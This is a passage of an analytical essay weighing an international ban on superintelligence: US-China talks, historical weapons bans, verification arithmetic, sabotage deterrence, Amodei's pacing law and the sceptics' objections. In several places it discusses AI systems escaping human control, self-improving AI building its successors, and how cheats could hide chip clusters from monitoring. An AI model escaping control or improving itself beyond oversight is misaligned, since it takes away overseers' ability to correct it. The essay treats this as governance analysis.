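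Washington's name for the talks, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, is misleading because Trump and Xi agreed to use "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The talks could therefore be about chatbots or drones. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

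Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, set out the dialogue's purpose in a speech that month. The two governments want to avoid misunderstandings and warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents. They also expect to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that Bessent warned against illusions about the two countries' differences and planned to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen.

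Trump and Xi met there, for the third time in 2026. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But the written statements after the talks didn't include this, and VOA's account mentions no formal session of the dialogue. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, which gives its commanders a reason to interpret such a promise loosely.

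These talks concern incidents and military use, on the assumption that both countries will keep building more capable systems. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital, a warning channel would help Beijing learn quickly that the attack wasn't deliberate, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from training the agent. By MIRI's table, the channel belongs to the second stage, while the unwritten promise on military decisions falls short even of the joint declaration in the first. Shared testing methods might matter more in the long run. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, for instance, would work only if American and Chinese institutes accepted each other's results.

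Most of the proposals at the UN did not include a ban either. Aguirre reports that its scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and that Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, none of which would require governments to forbid training runs.

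### Would China sign, and would it keep its word?

The most common objection to all these plans is that China would never sign a ban, or would sign and cheat. Miotti replies in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A system that escaped human control would threaten the Chinese Communist Party as much as the American government, and the Party is known for not tolerating rivals to its authority.

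People who want America to race to build superintelligence usually assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that, on those assumptions, a race risks war between the great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. They therefore see the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be sure that the other would too, and not as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

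Which of the two applies depends on how dangerous a government thinks the technology is. Suppose a government values sole control of a superintelligence at 100, mutual restraint at 60 and losing control at 0. If its rival holds back, racing is worth 100 × (1 − p), where p is the chance of losing control, so racing beats restraint when p is below 40 per cent. A government that values losing control at −500 would race only if p were below about 7 per cent.

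So Miotti's reply may persuade leaders in Beijing or Washington who already believe in the danger, but not a government that trusts its own engineers to keep control. Some influential people in China take the danger seriously. A former vice foreign minister signed the Beijing red lines in 2024, and the organisers said senior officials welcomed the meeting. But these are weak signs of what Xi would accept, and nobody can test them while the American president rejects a ban. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as an important first step. It also suggests that it may be more feasible to channel AI development than to restrict it.

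Cheating is a separate problem, because a government may fear superintelligence and still break the rules. The most likely violation is probably a small one. A ministry might let a favoured company train a model with three times the permitted computation, for profit or for the army, believing that this was nowhere near the dangerous level. That belief would be hard to refute, because nobody knows where the dangerous level is. A shared fear of extinction doesn't deter this kind of cheating, so a treaty has to rely on inspectors to deter it.

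Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding chips, so their draft lets both gather their own intelligence as well as send inspectors. American officials who say China would cheat have a good argument for strict verification, and Chinese officials could make the same argument about the United States. The risk of cheating would be an argument against any treaty only if the cheating were both undetectable and large enough to matter. A hidden cluster of a hundred chips might well go unnoticed, and by the draft's timetable it would need about four months to reach the prohibited training total.

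## Earlier bans on technologies before they were built

Governments have kept several weapons treaties, including a few that covered weapons nobody had yet used, though they have cheated on others. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence find this record encouraging. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre names human cloning, changes to inheritable human DNA, eugenics and advanced bioweapons as technologies that humanity chose not to develop or stopped developing.

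His examples are weaker than they look. Many governments practised eugenics for decades before they gave it up. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos. The Soviet Union built advanced bioweapons after signing a treaty against them. Human cloning is the strongest of his four examples. Scher and colleagues at MIRI make a smaller claim for their own precedents. They say earlier treaties show that states can put such rules into effect, not that the rules would stop superintelligence.

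### Blinding lasers

MIRI's example of a ban on a new technology is the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which states adopted in 1995. It forbids them to use laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, or to transfer them to anyone. It doesn't forbid designing, testing, making or storing these weapons, so it isn't really a ban on development. The weapons also already existed. Nobody had used them in battle, but a Chinese manufacturer was offering one for sale in 1995.

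Sweden had proposed a broader ban on using lasers against people in 1988, without success, according to a document in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). By 1995 the ICRC and Human Rights Watch had campaigned against blinding lasers, and the United States had dropped its opposition to a ban. The protocol banning these weapons has no inspectors, but it hardly needs them, because an army that blinded many enemy soldiers couldn't easily hide it.

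The legal scholar Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, reported that no member had ever violated the protocol and no state had used such a weapon in war. She was responding to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, which presented the protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons, machines that choose and attack targets by themselves. Crootof thinks blinding lasers were unusually easy to give up because armies knew exactly what they were renouncing and could still use lasers to dazzle enemies temporarily or even to kill them.

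Combining her research with a similar study by Sean Watts, she lists twelve features that help a ban succeed. It helps if the weapon is ineffective, replaceable, familiar, already subject to some regulation, unlikely to disrupt armies or societies, not yet in service, needlessly cruel, indiscriminate and a source of public concern. It also helps if states are committed, the ban is clear and narrow, and people can identify violations. She thinks only one of these features, public concern, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons.

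Superintelligence does slightly better on this list, because the public worries about it and no army has it. If nobody could control it, it would also be indiscriminate and useless as a weapon. But it is unfamiliar and would be enormously disruptive, and states aren't committed to a ban. It also lacks a clear definition, as autonomous weapons did. Crootof's *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015) argues that nobody had defined autonomy in weapons coherently, which led people to confuse legal arguments with ethical and political ones.

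An article on Just Security criticises the laser ban because a rule against one named technology can outlast the reason for it. Campaigners argued that laser blindness was incurable, but doctors may find a cure. A fixed compute threshold for AI would more likely become too weak.

### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Less than a year later, the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol that forbids any attempt to create a person genetically identical to another, living or dead. It binds only the countries that ratify it, roughly two dozen so far. Britain didn't sign but passed its own ban in 2001. The United States has no federal law specifically against cloning people, though several states ban it.

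France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against cloning babies in 2001. Nearly every government opposed cloning babies, but they disagreed about whether to also forbid cloning embryos for medical research. In 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Britain voted against it because its wording could be read as condemning the research too. A treaty on superintelligence could fail in the same way if governments that agree on banning superintelligence can't agree on whether to ban AGI or automated AI research.

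No one has proved that they cloned a person. A company linked to a religious sect claimed a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced evidence. No international body checks for violations, and the ban on human cloning has probably survived mainly because so few people want a cloned baby. Cloning animals also caused many deaths and deformities, and a country gains no power from having a clone. The restraint on editing embryos was weaker because an ambitious scientist could hope for fame. Nearly all other scientists in the field observed it, but He Jiankui needed only a small team to break it.

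### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is much stricter than the laser protocol. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. Several countries had already built them, but President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons seemed to make it unnecessary. The convention permits work on germs for protective or peaceful purposes, so whether a laboratory is legal can depend on what its staff intend.

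The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Soon after signing it, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its weapons programme under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised the suspected violation in 1980, but Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992, under Boris Yeltsin.

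The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington usually hesitates to act on treaty violations because it wants to protect negotiations. The Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention shows how long a large violation can last, though it isn't obvious what Washington could have done with the evidence it had. The convention's members later spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose defence and commercial secrets without catching cheats.

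MIRI's limits on training avoid these weaknesses, because inspectors would check them and nobody would have to prove intent. But its ban on AI research would be nearly as hard to enforce as the convention, since the staff of a small secret project could give a peaceful explanation for almost everything they did.

### Nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids putting nuclear weapons into orbit, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids fixing them to the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. The superpowers already had nuclear weapons but hadn't deployed them in either place, and as far as is publicly known, they never have.

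Countries gave up fairly little by making these promises. A bomb in orbit would have been less accurate and harder to control than a missile on land, and a submarine could hide better than anything fixed to the seabed. Even so, around 1969 the Soviet Union deployed a missile that came close to violating the ban on weapons in orbit. Its warhead would fly part of the way round the Earth and come down before completing an orbit. American officials decided that this was legal.

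Both treaties control where a country puts its weapons, but not which weapons it develops. In 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to attack satellites from orbit, which Russia denied. A country could legally develop such a weapon as long as it didn't launch it. A ban on superintelligence can't allow countries to come that close to breaking it, which is why MIRI's draft also covers the earlier steps.

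### Mechanisms from treaties on existing weapons

MIRI takes most of its machinery from treaties that limited weapons countries already had.

| Treaty | What it limited | What it lends MIRI's draft | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Large warships | Caps below what countries already have; inventories | Slowed competition until the mid-1930s, when Japan withdrew |
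| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons | Peaceful use in return for inspections, with cameras and seals | 191 parties, but several countries have since built bombs |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | A numerical cap | Came into force only in 1990 |
| START I, 1991 | American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | Exchange of site locations and test data; separation of similar-looking equipment | Hundreds of inspections in the first few years; ran its full term |
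| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Chemical weapons, including their development | Challenge inspections; deadlines for explaining suspicious activity | Members destroyed their declared stocks, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |

The naval treaty is the best counterexample to the claim that no industry would accept a limit below its current output, because the signatories scrapped dozens of large warships. But governments owned those ships and saved money by having fewer of them, while private companies would lose money under a limit on AI training.

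The meaning of the Threshold Test Ban's 150-kiloton limit was undisputed, but American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding it, relying on seismic readings that gave only a rough estimate of an explosion's size. Scher and colleagues say numerical caps prevent disputes over vague wording, which this one did, but it did not prevent disputes over compliance. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be just as clear, but inspectors would still have to measure the computation reliably.

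Challenge inspections have a less encouraging history. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member requested one, even though some suspected others of cheating. An accusation strains diplomatic relations, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. A government might well be more willing to request one if it thought its rival was close to superintelligence.

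The precedents MIRI cites for restricting research are mixed. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. When a magazine planned to explain the hydrogen bomb in 1979, the government sued to stop it, then dropped the case as moot. The United States also treated encryption as a military export until 1996, but encryption software spread around the world anyway. AI algorithms seem closer to encryption than to bomb-making, because people can copy them just as easily, while knowing how to make a bomb is of little use without uranium or plutonium. Limiting chips might restrict AI the way limiting uranium restricts bombs, but only while the algorithms need a lot of chips.

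The 1975 Asilomar conference is a more hopeful precedent. Biologists there agreed to voluntary guidelines on transferring genes between organisms, which ruled out certain experiments with dangerous germs. Regulators relaxed the rules within a few years as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than feared. AI researchers could learn from small models in the same way, though they might not be able to predict from them how a superintelligence would behave.

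The superpowers could sign such treaties without both wanting disarmament. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that governments have sought disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time, as the Nixon administration did in its 1972 treaty on missile defences. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) adds that Washington and Moscow used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The United States and China could likewise agree to a treaty partly to stop others from overtaking them. This weakens Trachtenberg's argument in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) that rivals' opposing aims make meaningful arms control impossible.

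### When governments hold back

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that states or inventors could have pursued but delayed or abandoned, though many still need checking. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them. States have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency ended a ten-year project to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

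Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens because they forget the weapons nobody built, or assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked. He has a point, but it is also easy to mistake the failure of a bad product for restraint. He says electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine. Poor batteries seem at least as good an explanation. By his own account, concern about risk, treaties or public pressure was the reason in only a few cases.

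He also concedes that AI lacks several things that made restraint easier. Projects were easier to abandon when they needed long development with an uncertain result and nothing to sell along the way, and when one institution controlled the work. Many companies are developing AI, and they can sell each new model while they work on the next.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because the monitoring needed to catch cheating may also reveal secrets that help the other side win a war. If no level of monitoring can catch cheating without revealing too much, no agreement is possible.

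Their model gives a condition for a deal that relies on spying alone. Let λ be the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the other side detects a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. Let S be the value of keeping the deal compared with having none, all of which the other side can offer as a reward. Let G be what the cheat would gain from success, compared with being caught, and k the cost of the programme. Leaving out the small discount for later payoffs, the deal can hold only if

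(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Suppose λ is 10 per cent, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. Cheating is then worth 9 units, and the deal holds if the other side would detect at least 39 per cent of unfinished programmes. If G rises to 1,000, cheating is worth 99 units, and even certain detection wouldn't deter it, because the cheat can lose at most 20. A government that expected superintelligence to bring permanent dominance would be in this position. If it expected to lose control of the superintelligence instead, G would be negative and it would have no reason to cheat, even without monitoring.

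The naval treaties worked without inspectors because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. Talks about limiting air forces failed because a factory could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers. Inspectors could have checked for this, but Britain feared they would discover its military weaknesses. A large data centre resembles a battleship in that satellites can find it. Its use is harder to monitor, as with an aircraft factory, because operators can switch from serving customers to training a new model without changing anything visible from outside.

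Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be easier to accept where civilian firms own the sites and the press already reports much of what happens than where the army runs the sites and the state is secretive. An American commercial data centre would therefore be easier to open to inspectors than a Chinese military one or an American one that serves the intelligence agencies. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) also describes proving compliance without helping spies as a central difficulty, now that the Cold War treaties have collapsed.

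Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s because the CIA had used their visits to contact his opponents, and because his palaces held information about his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons. MIRI cites the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998 as a precedent for using force against a country that breaks the rules, but according to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Under an AI treaty, a government that refused inspectors entry to a military data centre might be hiding a training run or only protecting its war plans, and its rivals would have to guess which.

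### How superintelligence compares

| Case | What the rules forbid | Did it exist? | Who wanted it | Who checks | Has the ban held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Use and transfer | Yes, but nobody had used it in war | A few armies, which had alternatives | No inspectors | Yes, as of 2015 |
| Human reproductive cloning | Creating a cloned person, in countries with a ban | Only in animals | Very few people | National authorities | Apparently |
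| Biological weapons | Development, production, possession and transfer | Yes | Several states | No inspectorate | No; the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit or on the seabed | Placing them there | The bombs did; the deployments didn't | The superpowers, but not much | Mainly each country's own surveillance | As far as anyone knows |
| Superintelligence, under MIRI's draft | Development and deployment, with limits on training and research | No, but companies sell its likely precursors | Several AI companies, and possibly governments | Inspectors, chip tracking and spying | No country has adopted it |

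The analogy is commercially weak because none of the four bans in the table threatened a large industry, whereas limits on AI would stop companies from developing their main product. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a closer commercial parallel. Scher and colleagues mention it as a case where Congress changed the law to carry out a treaty. The firms that made the chemicals could sell substitutes. Narrow AI could replace some of the business AI companies would lose, but probably not most of it.

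Military value is a bigger obstacle to banning superintelligence. States gave up blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in orbit because they had other weapons that served the same purposes, but they would have no substitute for a superintelligence that obeyed its owner.

The analogy to superintelligence is weakest because a single failure of a ban could be catastrophic. The world survived about two decades of Soviet cheating on the biological weapons ban, and the restraint on editing embryos continued after one pair of edited twins was born. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once.

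The Non-Proliferation Treaty is often considered one of the most successful arms-control agreements, but India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built nuclear explosives since it came into force in 1970, about one country every 14 years. If countries built superintelligence despite a ban at the same average rate, the chance of at least one doing so within twenty years would be about 76 per cent (1 − e^(−20/14)). For a 95 per cent chance that none did over the same period, the risk would have to stay below about 0.26 per cent a year.

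A superintelligence might be much harder to build in secret than a bomb, and MIRI's draft would allow other countries to attack a project to build one. The four countries also expected their bombs to make them safer. A government that believed a superintelligence would kill its own people would not have that motive to build one, and would see the technology as more like Teller's ten-gigaton bomb than an ordinary nuclear weapon.

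## Objections that a ban cannot work, and the replies

Even if negotiators agreed on a definition of superintelligence and China signed the treaty, critics would say that cheats could hide, that stopping them could mean war or mass surveillance, and that the world would give up cures to avoid a danger that may not exist.

### Secret projects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the argument about secrecy in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They point out that lawbreakers can ignore licensing rules and that inspecting data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper.

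Researchers who study verification are more hopeful, at least about large projects. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues count six largely independent ways to check on AI development, three that rely on hardware in or attached to the chips and three that rely on people. But they consider only projects with thousands of advanced chips, and engineers have yet to build or test much of the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspections can often make up for the missing technology.

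If each of six methods had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret project in a given year, and the chances were independent, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one succeeded that year (1 − 0.7⁶). In practice the methods wouldn't be fully independent, because a government that put smuggled chips on a military base and staffed it with loyal officers would defeat several of them at once.

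The size of the hidden stock matters greatly. The table assumes each H100 runs at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed and uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Hidden H100s | Electricity | Computation in one year | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 megawatts | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Just above MIRI's limit |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Over half the estimate for GPT-4 |
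| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | About six times the estimate for GPT-4 |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Just above Aguirre's hard cap |

The largest of these projects would use as much electricity as a city of more than 100,000 homes, so inspectors would have a good chance of finding it. A project with 1,000 chips could plausibly stay hidden for years.

Hidden chips could also run existing models. Aguirre estimates that 1,000 H100s could run between 100 and 1,000 copies of a model like GPT-4 at about the speed of human thought. If the cheats had stolen a model that could do AI research, they could use the copies to look for better algorithms, which would reduce the number of chips needed.

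A cheat would need a large hidden stock to get far beyond today's models, so the objection doesn't show that a ban would fail at once. It does show why MIRI's draft also restricts research into algorithms, which is much harder to detect than a data centre.

### Enforcement and war

MIRI's draft treaty allows air strikes on illegal data centres as a last resort, but hitting a Chinese or American data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Yudkowsky accepted some risk of nuclear war when he called for such strikes in 2023.

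Advocates can reply that a race carries the same risk. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a country with the only superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. A rival that expected such a disadvantage might attack while it still could, with or without a treaty.

A government considering a strike on a foreign project has to weigh the chance that the project would ruin the country if nobody stopped it against the chance that a strike would lead to a ruinous war. If the two outcomes are equally bad, it has reason to strike only when the first chance is larger. For example, if the chance of a ruinous war were 10 per cent, the government would strike if the project had a 20 per cent chance of ruining the country, but not if that chance were 5 per cent.

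A treaty could lower both numbers. Inspections and sanctions would stop some projects before they became dangerous. An attacker that had announced its target and its conditions for stopping would also be less likely to provoke a wider war. But a treaty might give a government a legal excuse to attack a fairly harmless project. MIRI's draft requires strikes to be proportionate, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether they were.

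The objection is strong against enforcing a ban on a nuclear-armed state that never agreed to it, but weaker against a treaty that both superpowers want, because most violations would be small enough to settle by inspection.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They think rivals can restrain one another without a treaty, through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name modeled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

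Any country that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence threatens all the others. It could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate its rivals. The rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and going as far as bombing the data centre. Since every government knows this, each should be deterred from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in this position.

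Under the plan, governments would make the arrangement more stable by saying in advance which actions would bring which response, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what goes on inside. They would also keep chips and model weights away from terrorists, and compete by making their own chips and using AI in their armies. The plan appeals to people who expect no treaty, because each country can act on its own.

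But MAIM relies on governments noticing a dangerous project in time. Even METR, which had Anthropic's private data, reported the company's acceleration about thirteen months after it began. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know less. Self-improvement could also happen in data centres that serve ordinary customers, and a government might have to attack many of them to stop it.

MAIM's threshold for retaliation is also vague. MIRI's draft forbids training above a measurable limit, while MAIM punishes "destabilizing" projects, and Hendrycks and colleagues list defining that threshold among the hard problems. If America and China advanced at the same speed, neither might appear to be bidding for dominance, and both could approach superintelligence without knowing how to control it. If MAIM was already in force in 2025, it didn't stop Anthropic from letting Claude lead a quarter of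 its AI research a year later. MAIM's defenders could reply that this wasn't yet a bid for dominance, but they would then need to explain what would count as one.

Sabotage seems more useful for backing up a treaty than for replacing one, and MIRI's draft already uses it that way.

### Surveillance

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that governments will need increasingly draconian measures to restrict powerful AI as it becomes easier to build. MIRI's draft would monitor researchers as well as chips.

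Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement could help authoritarian governments in some ways, but they think the present course is riskier. AI could enable a government to conduct mass surveillance, spread propaganda and run a police state. Hendrycks and colleagues, who don't propose a ban, likewise fear that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime impossible to overthrow.

This is a good reply for chips, because the main alternatives to a ban would track them too. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced chips reliably, using inventories and chips that can report their location. Amodei supports an American bill on chip security. A country that rejected a ban might well end up with a similar register of chips.

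The reply is less convincing about people. Under a treaty, a mathematician could face questions about ideas she had written down but never run on a computer. MIRI compares this with an uncontrolled race, but a critic could compare it with ordinary regulation of AI companies, which would intrude less on researchers. The treaty would also concentrate power by giving the United States and China a veto over other countries' large training runs. And if algorithms kept improving, governments would eventually have to monitor private computers or let the ban lapse.

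### Medicine and economic growth

A ban might prevent enormous gains. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

MIRI's researchers acknowledge the loss, and also expect their agreement to hurt industry and financial markets and to give up America's technological lead. They weigh this against a chance of extinction that many experts put at around 10 per cent. They note that Amodei himself has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent, though such a catastrophe needn't kill everyone.

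Rough arithmetic allows a comparison between the deaths a ban might cause by delaying AI and those it might prevent. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent half of those deaths and a ban delayed this by twenty years, 600 million people who might have lived longer would die. A 10 per cent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive amounts to an expected 820 million deaths. On these figures, a ban would save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 7 percentage points.

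Years of life are probably a fairer measure, because disease mostly kills older people and extinction would kill everyone. If a cure gives a patient 15 more years on average, and extinction would take 40 years from each person, a ban would save more years than it loses if it reduced the risk of extinction by just under 3 percentage points. Counting future generations would lower that figure much further, as would counting the cures that narrow medical AI could provide during the ban. But if nobody had become better at controlling AI by the time the ban ended, it would only have postponed the risk.

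The economic loss could also be large. If AI could raise growth from 3 to 6 per cent a year, a twenty-year ban would leave the world economy about 44 per cent smaller than it would be without the ban. The economy would still be about 80 per cent larger than when the ban began.

Someone who accepts both Amodei's forecast of the benefits and MIRI's estimate of the danger should probably favour a ban if it would remove most of that danger. Amodei disagrees because he thinks careful developers can remove most of the danger without a ban.

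### Amodei's speed limit

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei argues that the danger of AI depends on how people train, test and guard their models, so the chance of disaster is not fixed. He also argues that safe AI can help defend against careless or malicious AI. He opposes stopping or pausing development because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely.

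He proposes a law with five parts, which would apply only to companies at the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as hacking, biological misuse and loss of control. Regulators could block training, internal use or release.
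- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work.
- Regulators would stop companies from passing certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computation but gives no values for the levels.

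He proposes the waiting period to address recursive self-improvement. He thinks it is dangerous for AI to build its own successors without human involvement or understanding, but he doesn't want to ban the many lesser uses of AI in research. He suggests a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei says the delay helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security problems.

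The waiting period alone would only loosely limit the speed of research, especially because companies could keep using older models for research in the meantime. Suppose training took no time and each new model doubled the speed of research. With a 90-day wait, speed could double about four times a year, making research 16 times as fast. A 60-day wait would allow six doublings, making it 64 times as fast, and a 14-day wait would allow 26. Real progress would be slower because training takes time and chips may be scarce.

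Common Dreams (2026) reported that Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI called the proposed periods "too fast". In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude would bring an AI that nobody could stop. Six waits of 14 days would then postpone the disaster by 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days by 12 to 18 months. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop even if its competitors don't.

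That calculation assumes that the delay changes only the date. Amodei wants the extra time for safety research, and one more year could matter a lot if people used it well. Advocates of a ban reply that nobody knows how much time safety research needs, so the law should specify what researchers must achieve before development continues.

The fifth part of Amodei's law does tie progress to safety, but regulators would have to judge whether a company had done enough. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a similar scheme, in which companies must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He argues that nobody knows how to make that case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the auditors would rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to approve the model. A company could also discover a dangerous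 method and have it stolen without deploying anything. A ban would make such judgements unnecessary while it lasted, but somebody would have to make them before lifting it.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei says people can build AI safely but doesn't explain why. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Such a pause would remove Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, leaving only AI's benefits and his confidence in safety as reasons to object. If he would still say no, a verified treaty with China wouldn't win him over.

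### Doubts about the danger

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is the right thing to worry about. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning something like electricity or the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They argue that the full effects of a new method take decades, because companies have to build products with it and customers have to reorganise their work. They add that an AI system gets power only when people give it some, and that engineers know many ways to limit its access and monitor it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can build AI, because restrictions would leave the technology in a few hands.

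Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that systems based on language models will never rival human intelligence, and has compared their intelligence to a cat's, according to To Vima.

Others distrust Anthropic's motives for warning about self-improving AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* calls the warning politically fraught, because Anthropic asked to slow a race in which it is near the front. But a self-serving warning can still be right. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic has understated both the risks and the "extraordinary barriers" to controlling the technology.

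Evidence from AI companies counts against the argument that adoption will be slow. By Anthropic's count, Claude came to lead a quarter of the company's AI research within six months. An AI company can use a model to build a better one without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an AI laboratory is about the easiest place to adopt AI, and that faster research there doesn't give a model power anywhere else.

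The case for a ban doesn't require certainty that the sceptics are wrong. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that AI is normal technology, and thinks the chance of extinction is 15 per cent if it isn't, would put the overall risk at 3 per cent. At that level, a twenty-year ban that removed the whole risk would save about as many years of life as it lost. At 95 per cent confidence, the risk would fall below 1 per cent, and the same ban would do more harm than good unless future generations were counted too.

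### Political will

MIRI's researchers conceded in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement didn't exist. The British and American bills of 2026 show that some lawmakers now want a ban, but neither government does.

Kanishka Narayan, a minister, argued that Britain had no need of a law because it had in effect already banned superintelligence. He told a Labour conference event that the country lacks the power and data centres to build one, and that its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model, according to Breese (2026) in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*. But these obstacles aren't safety rules, and companies could build data centres or pay for the text they use. Nor would British copyright law prevent anyone from training a superintelligence abroad.

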